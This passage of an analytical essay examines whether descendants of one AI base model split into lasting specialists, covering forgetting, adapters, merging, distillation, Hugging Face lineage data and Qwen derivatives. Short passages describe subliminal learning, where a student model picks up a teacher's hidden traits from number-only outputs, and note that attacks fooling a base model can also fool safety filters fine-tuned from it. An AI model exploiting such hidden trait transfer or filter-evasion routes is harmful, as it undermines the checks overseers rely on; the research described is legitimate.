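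Much of this loss seems avoidable. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights under many settings. When they trained it to choose software tools, smaller training steps and smaller batches of examples reduced the gain by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier skills.

They also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that can see a worked example. When they chose the settings for both new and old skills, they got these results, in percentage points:

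| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning: gain | Loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Choosing software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The legal task looks most like a real trade-off. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points elsewhere, the gain on bar questions shrank to 7.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 8.6 with self-distillation. But a model that gains 26.7 points in law and loses 5.4 elsewhere is still close to the all-purpose competitor that eliminates specialists. Most of the losses were in tests of writing code, solving mathematics problems or following instructions, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. Some of the knowledge that seems lost may therefore still be in the weights.

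Forgetting may come at least partly from how developers train a model rather than from the narrowness of the task. *CapTrack* (2026) compared further training on legal material with further training on general instructions and found that the general material did not consistently cause less forgetting.

#### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

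Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent, and otherwise gets it wrong. If reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, the model ends up using A about 86 percent of the time and B 14 percent, which preserves their original ratio. If the model is instead trained to imitate a textbook that always uses B, it ends up using B every time. Both trained models always solve the problem, but the KL divergence from the base model is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the fully correct solution closest to the base model.

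In experiments with a model of 3 billion weights, reinforcement learning left earlier skills nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but damaged earlier skills, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

Joshi and colleagues dispute that imitation itself causes the forgetting. They reran an experiment from another study in which supervised fine-tuning had caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

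Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run and used them as examples for supervised training. Training on the examples in their original order caused substantially more forgetting than training on them in shuffled order. Mixing earlier successes back into reinforcement learning reduced the forgetting. Since forgetting varies so much with settings and even with the order of examples, the amount caused by any one method is weak evidence of what the best method could achieve.

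#### Small adapters

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W$ of the base model:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in $W$.

Having few new weights does not reliably limit forgetting:

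- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small older model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with adapters. But the adapters ended with a lower average accuracy, 59.5 percent against 64.5.
- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods when they had learned about equally well. On one set of questions, both models learned 168 new answers, while full fine-tuning lost 188 old ones and the adapter lost 176.
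- *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found that adapters did more damage. Full fine-tuning on clinical guidelines cost 1.9 or 4.7 points on unrelated tests, depending on the training data, and adapters lost 6.0 points in one comparison.

The BERT result may therefore mostly show that an adapter forgets less when it learns less. But removing an adapter restores the base model exactly, an advantage these scores don't measure.

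#### When a model runs out of room

Some forgetting is unavoidable in a model that is nearly full. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights holds between 1.75 and 3.5 gigabytes.

Marek and colleagues trained two very small models on English, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by losing English. So when a model has spare capacity, a developer can prevent nearly all forgetting without the original training data.

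The models in the English–Spanish comparison had only 6 million weights, so the result may not carry over exactly to commercial ones. It still matters for an AI lineage, because developers often make a model cheap to run by keeping it small and training it for a very long time, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. Cheap models are therefore the most likely to be full, so a limit on price can produce a trade-off in skill that a larger model wouldn't have.

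### Specialists against general models

Old comparisons between specialist and general models are a poor guide to current models. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 often beat Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, but both models are now obsolete.

A fair test compares specialist and general models that cost the same to run. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) comes close by comparing medical models with general ones of about the same size. It scores each model by win rate, which reflects how well the model does against the others across a set of tests.

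| Medical model | General model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B, its base | 0.502 against 0.461 | not reported |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen3 30B, a newer model | 0.552 against 0.559 | 0.476 against 0.413 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B, its base | 0.598 against 0.603 | 0.568 against 0.516 |

Medical training gave MedGemma an advantage of 0.041 over its base, about as much as moving up one size class. Average win rates were 0.455 for small models, 0.502 for medium ones and 0.546 for large ones. A general model of the same generation would therefore need considerably more computing power to match MedGemma.

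But the advantage can disappear quickly. Qwen3 30B did slightly better than Baichuan-M2 on tasks with checkable answers, even though it does much less computation because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. A newer general model can overtake an older specialist, until somebody fine-tunes the newer model for medicine.

Commercial general models had the highest win rates of all, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 0.663 on tasks with checkable answers. Other comparisons with leading general models disagree:

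- In psychiatry, *PsychiatryBench* (2025) reports that general models surpassed even the best medical ones.
- *Profiling Hallucinations* found that task-specific models were more accurate than general ones at matching terms to standard medical vocabularies.
- US physicians who did not know which system had written each answer preferred a specialised clinical tool to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). The paper also cites a recent study with the opposite result.
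- For medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialists often won on the kinds of image they had trained on, but that adapted general models were a good alternative for rare kinds.
- Outside medicine, *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested models on finding signs of anxiety in social media posts. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights scored 0.812, GPT-5.6 Luna 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.846.

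The choice of comparison model explains part of the disagreement. The two commercial models in the anxiety test differed from each other by more than the specialist differed from either. The physicians' result may also have little to do with the specialised tool's weights. The physicians rated the tool as better sourced and easier to verify, which could be due to how it searches the medical literature. A general model could use the same search.

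None of these studies tested whether specialists could survive in a market. The comparisons at equal size suggest that a specialist can outperform its base model at the same running cost. That advantage is enough to keep medical weights in use, but perhaps only as part of a system built around the base model.

### Price, speed and memory

A large model that matched every specialist's answers would still cost more to run than a small one. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new AI chip, cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. By the same estimate, small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls made to large models in three software frameworks for AI agents. The chip's makers have an interest in such figures, but larger models certainly need more memory and computation.

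Small size and specialisation are separate advantages. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a general model with 26 billion weights did as well overall as GPT-5 on 30 tasks that required using tools. Each successful task cost about a fifteenth as much as with GPT-5 when the model ran on a desktop computer, and about a third as much when it ran on a rented data-centre chip. Price alone could therefore split a lineage into large and small general models, without any specialists.

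Specialising can also save money without shrinking the model. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan-M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than its base model, which is the same size, because it wrote less text while reasoning.

Whether a small specialist is worth its cost depends on how much work it gets. Suppose three kinds of work each need their own specialist, a chip costs $2 an hour, and one chip running a general model can answer 1,000 requests an hour. Suppose also that the small specialists run four times as fast, a ratio that *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports for two sizes of vision model.

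| Requests per hour for each kind of work | Three specialists | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 chips, $6 | 1 chip, $2 |
| 10,000 | 9 chips, $18 | 30 chips, $60 |

The general model is cheaper when demand is low, because the specialists' chips sit mostly idle, but the specialists cost less than a third as much when demand is high. Training a specialist also costs money, which *Multimodality as Supervision* points out is eventually repaid by heavy use. These specialists could therefore last once established but fail to spread while they are still rare.

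### Undoing a split

Lenski's S and L had no way to recombine their abilities, but AI developers have several ways to recombine specialists.

#### Merging weights

The simplest method, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model's weights $\theta_0$ from each specialist's weights $\theta_i$ and adds the differences back to the base, scaled by a constant $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_0).$$

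This works best between close relatives, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Models that share a base use the same weights for roughly the same purposes. Two models trained from scratch may do the same job with different weights, and averaging them scrambles both.
2. After one training step, a specialist's difference from the base is $-\eta\nabla L_i(\theta_0)$. Adding up the differences for coding and drafting gives $-\eta\nabla(L_{\text{code}}+L_{\text{draft}})$, which is exactly the step that training on both tasks at once would have taken.
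3. After more steps, each specialist's gradient depends on where its own training has taken it. The sum no longer matches joint training, and the error grows as the specialists move apart.
4. Some weights have now moved in opposite directions in the two specialists. Adding those changes cancels part of what each one learned.

*Model Merging* (2026) gives the mathematical argument in steps 2 and 3 and reports a test result that fits it. Merging specialists trained until they stopped improving gave no better results than merging specialists trained on their data only once. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that the best length of training depends strongly on the merging method.

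Merging specialists can reduce accuracy substantially. In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged eight image classifiers that shared a base model. The separate classifiers averaged about 90 percent accuracy, and the merged model averaged about 74 percent. With a larger base model, the figures were 94 and 86 percent, so the loss was about half as large.

Newer methods reduce the interference. *Learning Not To Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each specialist before merging so that it behaves like the base model on other specialists' tasks. With language models, this improved on the best earlier methods by up to 2.9 percent. *SMAT* (2026) trains specialists from the start to merge well. Developers who expect to reunite their specialists can therefore prepare for it with less than 2 percent training overhead.

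Merging is less dependable when nobody has planned for it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on four base models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved performance.

Merging also works worst on the tasks where a specialist can improve most on its base model. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found larger losses on tasks that the base model had done badly to begin with. A specialist in a field new to its base model would therefore be harder to merge back than one that had improved an existing skill.

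#### Swapping parts on one base

Adapters avoid the problem of combining changes by keeping them separate. A server can hold one base model and many adapters in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* finds that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning from the small and medium-sized datasets typical of this kind of training. They fall behind only when a dataset contains more information than they can store.

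For reinforcement learning, even an adapter of rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information (right or wrong), the run provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information. At two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 6 megabytes and the base model 16 gigabytes.

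Using several adapters on one base also solves the problem of idle chips, because all the specialists share a chip. In the quiet market above, three adapters together would need one chip, as the general model did.

Developers can also combine specialists in one model. Branch-Train-MiX, a method from researchers at Meta, copies a base model and trains each copy on a different field. It then places the copies' feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, side by side as "experts", averages the remaining weights, and trains a router to choose experts for each token. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, lets organisations train experts on private data without sharing it. Each organisation trains its expert alongside a fixed copy of the shared model so that the experts will work together once combined. Anyone running the combined model can leave an expert out.

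A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights at a time, but all of them must stay in memory. It can therefore replace separate specialists well in a data centre but poorly on a phone.

The specialist can also stay a separate model. Tang and colleagues had each specialist answer first, then passed its answer to the parent model, which wrote the final reply. The combination scored 2.2 points below the specialists in mathematics and 2.1 below in coding, and on general skills it averaged within 2.2 points of the parents. Running two models takes more compute than running one. The model that writes the final reply doesn't have to be the specialist's parent. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was given answers from a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights, its average error in estimating nutrients fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's error alone.

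#### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation can combine specialists that have drifted too far apart to merge, because the student needs only their outputs. It can also preserve old skills. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, the student showed the same balance between gaining the new skill and forgetting old ones as its teacher.

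A student may also pick up more than its developer intended. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, the teacher's favourite animal came through even after the researchers had removed everything except numbers from its output. The effect depends on a shared base for much the same reason as merging does. Suppose a teacher's weights differ from the base by $\Delta$, and $J$ describes how a small change in the base's weights changes its output on some text. The teacher's output then differs from the base's by about $J\Delta$. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small training step to match that output changes its weights by

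$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights can't move away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. A student with a different base has a different $J$, so this guarantee doesn't hold. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind.

In practice, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. In one test, the base model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals, and the student mentioned them in 50.4 percent after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The figure fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. Cloud and colleagues found the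 effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so adapters may not be the whole explanation.

Specialists that use adapters on the same base model and share a standard prompt would meet the conditions for subliminal learning. But the traits in these experiments were preferences, not skills. Subliminal learning might make a coding model and a legal model more alike in manner without enabling either to do the other's work.

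### Which trade-offs could keep lineages apart

For a large model in a data centre, the skill trade-offs measured so far favour one base model with interchangeable parts. Careful training avoids most forgetting, and adapters or experts can supply the skills that remain hard to combine. These parts may specialise permanently, but they share a base and don't compete with it. When a better base appears, developers can train new parts for it.

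Separate weights make more sense when a specialist has to learn more than an adapter can hold, especially in a field the base model handles badly. But the niche for such a specialist may last only one generation of base models. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a base model learns more about a field and forgets less when a little of the field's data is included in its original training than when that data is added later. So a developer who sees demand for a specialist can include data from its field when training the next base model.

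Limits on price, speed and memory are more likely to last. A phone can't hold every expert, and a small model that has nearly filled its capacity can't learn a new field without losing something else. Swapping parts is also harder under these limits. Small specialists with plenty of users could therefore coexist with a large general model.

The small models might not be descendants of the original model, though, because fine-tuning doesn't shrink a model and distillation passes on no weights. Developers could keep them in the same lineage by pruning, which removes some of a large model's weights and keeps the rest. If developers trained small models from scratch instead, the limits that favour lasting specialists would also end the single lineage's monopoly.

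## Observation: the descendants of published base models

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can list the model it came from. These entries show what developers actually make from a base model, which fine-tuning experiments can't show. Laufer and colleagues used the entries to link 1.86 million models into family trees.

One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The base has 18 children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but their descendants extend the tree to five generations. Many trees on the site are wide and shallow, with most members made directly from the base, though some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

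Merges are much rarer than the other kinds of descent. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, merged models accounted for 3.8 percent of downloads among the most popular models in 2023 and 1.3 percent in 2025. Constant merging could stop a lineage from splitting, as random mating did in Dieckmann and Doebeli's simulations, but developers who publish their models seem to merge too rarely to prevent a split.

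### How reliable the trees are

Naming a parent is optional, and nobody checks the answer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* describes a way to infer the parent without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability that a model gives to the answers in its training data, and the model's own children inherit the increase. For a task with $n$ example questions and their answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the method compares two models $f$ and $m$ by

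$$G(f,m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_m(a_i)-\ell_f(a_i)\bigr],$$

where $\ell_m(a_i)$ is the average log-probability per token that model $m$ gives to answer $a_i$ when it sees the question. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on law and then fine-tunes the result on code. The final model beats the base on both law and code, but it beats the legal model only on code. The legal model is therefore its parent, and the base is its grandparent.

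On 25 test trees, the method found the right parent for 74 percent of models when given the original training examples. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in a tree of seven models. But the method needs a list of all the tasks that developers trained on, and it assumes that no generation is missing and that nobody merged any models.

Laufer and colleagues also define a family more narrowly than the companies do. They treat each of the many sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models as the root of a separate tree, so the "Qwen family" is a brand that covers many lineages.

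### What descendants inherit and what they change

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the descriptive labels attached to each model, such as its task, language and licence. Relatives had more in common than random pairs did, and the labels changed in consistent directions:

- In 15 percent of parent–child pairs the licence differed, and the child's was usually more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.
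- Base models tended to list many languages, while their fine-tuned children listed one or a few, most often English.
- The task differed in 23 percent of pairs.
- The child's documentation was about half as long as the parent's.

These siblings moved away from their parent in the same direction. That looks more like one population adapting to one set of demands than like branching, which should make siblings move apart. The drift towards English is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that each language is a niche, because the children should then have spread across many languages.

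Labels are weak evidence about the models, though. A fine-tuned model whose developer lists only English can often still answer in French. Software fills in some descriptions, so two siblings may look alike because their developers used the same tool. An average can also hide a minority of children that diverged from the rest.

Test results give better evidence of inheritance. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) used the scores of 2,934 models on more than 21,000 questions to predict how other models would do. Adding ancestry to the predictions raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Descendants therefore inherit their parents' strengths and weaknesses along with their labels, as the theory of branching requires.

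#### A role that fine-tuning seldom reaches

Some roles are hard to reach from an existing model. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) studied the origin of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50 were vision-language models. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models, 94.5 percent had a vision-language model as their parent.

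About 60 percent of vision-language models had no recorded parent. Cebrian compares them to the few founders of an island population, whose descendants multiply. Many of these models are probably less independent than they look, since developers often build a vision-language model around the weights of a text model. If the developers leave the parent field empty, the model counts as a new root.

Vision-language models can also handle plain text, so they may replace text models instead of coexisting with them, even though the two look like separate types in a single ecosystem. Alibaba presented Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, as "natively" multimodal. If other developers do the same, the text-only type may disappear.

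### The descendants of Qwen 2.5

Qwen has more recorded derivatives than any other family. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 in the summer of 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure in August as more than 300,000. Alibaba presumably counts different sites or defines a derivative differently.

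The growth took off with Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024. Its descendants include most of the kinds one might expect:

| Kind | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Sailor2 | South-East Asian languages |
| Profession | Baichuan-M2 | Medicine |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-Coder | Writing and repairing code |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Problems that need many steps |
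| Role-play | EVA-Qwen2.5 | Fiction and playing characters |
| Vision | Qwen2.5-VL | Images and text together |
| Compressed | Quantized copies of most of the above | Cheaper hardware |

Some of these specialists have themselves been fine-tuned for more specific tasks. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's descent, used 16 fine-tunes of four small vision-language models, two of which were Qwen models. The fine-tunes included models for reading printed text, finding documents, medical reasoning and controlling robots.

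Adapting models to different hardware also seems to produce many variants. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, and much of this work adapted models to their own chips. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports these figures from Hugging Face's summer report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The article also says that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tunes, quantizations or other adaptations of Chinese models. American companies thus met their needs by adapting Chinese base models, whereas Baciak and colleagues expected national differences to fragment AI.

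#### How use is spread

Very few of these models have many users. Of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, 85.6 percent had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5 percent accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, about 22,000 of the 151,448 reached 200 downloads.

Many of the others were probably meant only for their creators' own use. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that about half of the models it collected from Hugging Face had no task label, and inferred from their low use that most of these were experiments or inactive.

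There is no published breakdown of Qwen downloads by kind of descendant, but *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open language models, gives figures for individual models. By May 2026, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Qwen 2.5 had 24.7 million downloads, compared with 22.2 million for Alibaba's own chat model of the same size. A descendant can thus attract more interest than the version its original developer promotes.

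Compressed versions are popular across the whole site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that quantized models rose from 3.8 percent of downloads in 2024 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models for easier use accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models less than a year old. These figures support the earlier suggestion that price and memory create more durable niches than subject matter does. But a compressed copy does the same work as its parent on a cheaper machine, so its popularity is better evidence of demand for small models than for specialists.

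### What happened when the next base appeared

Alibaba released Qwen 3 in April 2025, seven months after Qwen 2.5. If the new base had simply replaced the old one, downloads of Qwen 2.5 should have dried up. Lambert and Brand list total downloads up to 23 May 2026, which give these averages over each model's lifetime of about 20 or 13 months:

| Size in billions of weights | Qwen 2.5: total | Per month | Qwen 3: total | Per month |
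|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | 42.9 million | 2.1 million | 108 million | 8.3 million |
| 7 or 8 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million | 63 million | 4.8 million |
| 14 | 37.6 million | 1.9 million | 17.1 million | 1.3 million |
| 32 | 22.2 million | 1.1 million | 34.1 million | 2.6 million |

The new models were ahead in downloads at two sizes and behind at the other two. But an average can't show whether people were still choosing Qwen 2.5 in 2026, and old models collect many downloads that involve no choice. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their software. *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore excludes downloads of models more than a year old from many of its comparisons.

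The same problem affects a finding from Hugging Face's summer report. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). This could mean that old types persist, or only that old software keeps running.

Some, but not all, kinds of specialist model reappeared when Qwen 3 succeeded Qwen 2.5. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, built its medical model M2 on Qwen 2.5 and then built a new one, M3, on Qwen 3. Vision models also reappeared, and by May 2026 the smallest Qwen3-VL had 206.8 million downloads, compared with 80 million for the smallest Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba had made a separate Qwen2.5-Math, but it launched Qwen 3 without a mathematics version. The general models now had a mode for long step-by-step reasoning, which covered much of the same work.

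In the theory of branching, a general improvement can have two outcomes, and these cases match them. Developers can pass the improvement on to each specialist, as Baichuan did, or the improved general model can make a specialist unnecessary. Three examples are too few to show which is more common. That would require tracking thousands of derivatives by role from before a new base model appeared until well after. Lambert and Brand's figures don't track individual derivatives this way.

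#### Competition between families

Lambert and Brand track which company's models developers choose as a base. They count only derivatives with more than five downloads and leave out simple repackaging.

| Company | Highest share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | under 5% |
| Meta (Llama) | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

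Developers have thus changed their preferred base twice in about two years. A specialised model whose base falls out of favour misses later improvements unless somebody rebuilds it on the new base. If bases keep changing this fast, few specialised weight files will last long, whether or not the roles they fill survive.

Llama and Google's Gemma nonetheless each kept about a tenth of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time. Lambert and Brand call this period an equilibrium, but Qwen's share was still rising. The steady shares might reflect real niches, or they might reflect developers who had not yet switched models.

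By another measure, Llama did much worse. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, recorded Meta's share of the text that open models processed. That share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, though the zero means only that no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter supplied monthly figures. Even so, the contrast shows that developers can go on fine-tuning a family after most users of a hosted service have left it.

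### Derivatives that live on other models' output

In Lenski's experiment, one type of bacteria lived partly on acetate that the other released. The nearest counterpart among AI models is probably a safety filter. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and Alibaba made Qwen3Guard from Qwen 3 in a similar way. A filter is useful only while other models are answering questions, so it can't displace them all. If they produce more text, it has more to check.

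The filter depends technically on the model that answers questions, but that model works without a filter. Commercially, each can depend on the other, because a bank that refuses to use an unfiltered chatbot will buy both models or neither.

The filter doesn't depend on its sibling, though. Llama Guard can check text from Qwen, so it would still be useful if Llama disappeared. Shared ancestry may even make the filter worse at its job, since prompts that fool a base model tend to work on models fine-tuned from it too. An attack that gets past the chatbot could also get past the filter. A general model with a suitable prompt can also check its own output, so the filter's niche lasts only while a small separate model does the job better or more cheaply.

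Filters can be popular. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, although it checks photographs from people as well as AI-generated pictures.

Draft models come closer to mutual dependence. A small draft model guesses the next few words, and a large model checks all the guesses at once, which is faster than writing the words one at a time. The draft model is useless without a large model whose answers it can predict. The large model can work alone but is faster with the draft model, whereas Lenski's L type had no obvious need for S.

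#### Food that a model needs only once

Other derivatives depend on another model's output during training. DeepSeek made its popular Qwen derivative by training Qwen 2.5 on answers from R1, DeepSeek's own much larger model. The derivative has Qwen's weights and some of R1's skill. It did not need R1 after training, whereas the S bacteria needed fresh acetate every day. This kind of training creates new types, but their survival does not depend on the model that supplied the answers.

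Developers can also use specialists' output to train a new general model. According to its technical report on Qwen 3, Alibaba used Qwen2.5-VL to extract text from documents for the training data, and Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder to help write more of it. In bacteria, a by-product supports a second type, but here the specialists' output strengthened a competitor that could take over part of their work.

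Repackaged models depend on a steady supply of new base models. Unsloth, which publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research. Many of its copies are of Alibaba's Qwen models. Without Unsloth, Alibaba would still have its models, but fewer people could run them on their own computers. Both organisations benefit, though the exchange is more between them than between their models, and either could take over the other's work.

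### Testing for coexistence

A derivative's presence on Hugging Face doesn't show that anybody uses it. Evidence that types coexist would have to come from continued use, continued maintenance by developers and, above all, a type's recovery after it becomes rare.

An accidental test of recovery took place in 2024, when the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and other people uploaded it again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* lists two such copies among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 3.5 percent of downloads between them. People clearly still wanted the model. But it already had millions of users and a large collection of add-ons, so the copies' success doesn't show that a type gains from being rare. The copies also show a flaw in the rule of ignoring old models, because a re-uploaded model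 counts as new.

Slowing growth doesn't prove that types coexist, either here or in the competitions between *E. coli* mutants. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then faster, and then more slowly again. To test for coexistence, researchers would need to see what happens after a type loses users for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as a licensing dispute.

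Researchers could collect better data during the next change of base. In early December 2026, Qwen was uploading the first Qwen 4 models to Hugging Face. Researchers could start following the existing medical, coding and role-play derivatives now, count distinct users instead of downloads, and record whether each role moves to Qwen 4, stays on an older base or merges into the general model. They would also need figures from people who run models privately, since a company can download a file once and serve it to millions of customers.

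The largest gap concerns closed models, which account for 80 percent of AI use according to an estimate cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose which of their models began with the weights of another. One product name may cover several fine-tuned models, and two products may share the same weights. Outsiders can use the method for inferring ancestry from probabilities only if the company lets them measure the probability of any text they choose. A large closed developer may already run many specialised descendants of one base model, which would resemble a one-lineage world more closely than anything on Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company can see how its models are related.

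## Argument: would coexisting descendants be separate centres of power?

Suppose that a lineage does split, and that its coding, medical and engineering models coexist as durably as Lenski's S and L. An optimist could then argue as follows:

1. One lineage displaces all its rivals.
2. Its descendants specialise, and each does its own work better than the others can.
3. People and other models come to rely on each specialist, so each becomes hard to replace.
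4. Because any specialist could stop cooperating, the others have to take it into account.
5. The specialists therefore check one another, and the world again has several centres of power.

The experiments and observations so far bear mainly on step 2. Even if specialists do coexist, the conclusion doesn't follow. The specialists could be as indispensable as a hospital's surgeons and accountants and still answer to one board. For coexisting descendants to be independent powers, four more conditions have to hold:

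- Different people or systems control their weights and the computers they run on.
- They pursue different goals.
- They don't all fail on the same occasions.
- Each can keep going if the others stop cooperating.

Separate control comes closest to what multipolarity means. The other conditions affect whether separately controlled models would actually restrain one another.

### Control of weights and computing power

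A model can act only while a computer runs it, and whoever controls the computer can stop the model or replace its weights. If one company runs a coding model and a medical model in its own data centre, it can switch off both, even if they differ in every weight.

Counting owners can overstate how divided control is. Suppose 1,000 companies own copies of a model but rent all their chips from three cloud providers. Those three providers could together stop every copy by refusing service. If the providers all buy their chips from one manufacturer, that manufacturer can't stop the copies today, but it can decide who will have working hardware in five years. Updates can create a similar dependence. A company with last year's weights can keep using them, but it may lose its customers if the original developer stops supplying new versions.

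Training adapters on one base model is the cheapest way to specialise, but it allows the least separate control, because whoever controls access to the base model controls all the specialists. Specialists with their own complete weights, such as small models that run on phones, are much harder to recall.

### How far fine-tuning changes a model's goals

Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, so researchers mostly study its answers to questions about values. By that measure, fine-tuning can push copies of one base model to opposite positions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on reworded versions of 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from 0 to 100 percent.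 Among the copies' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0 percent in one copy to 99 percent in another.

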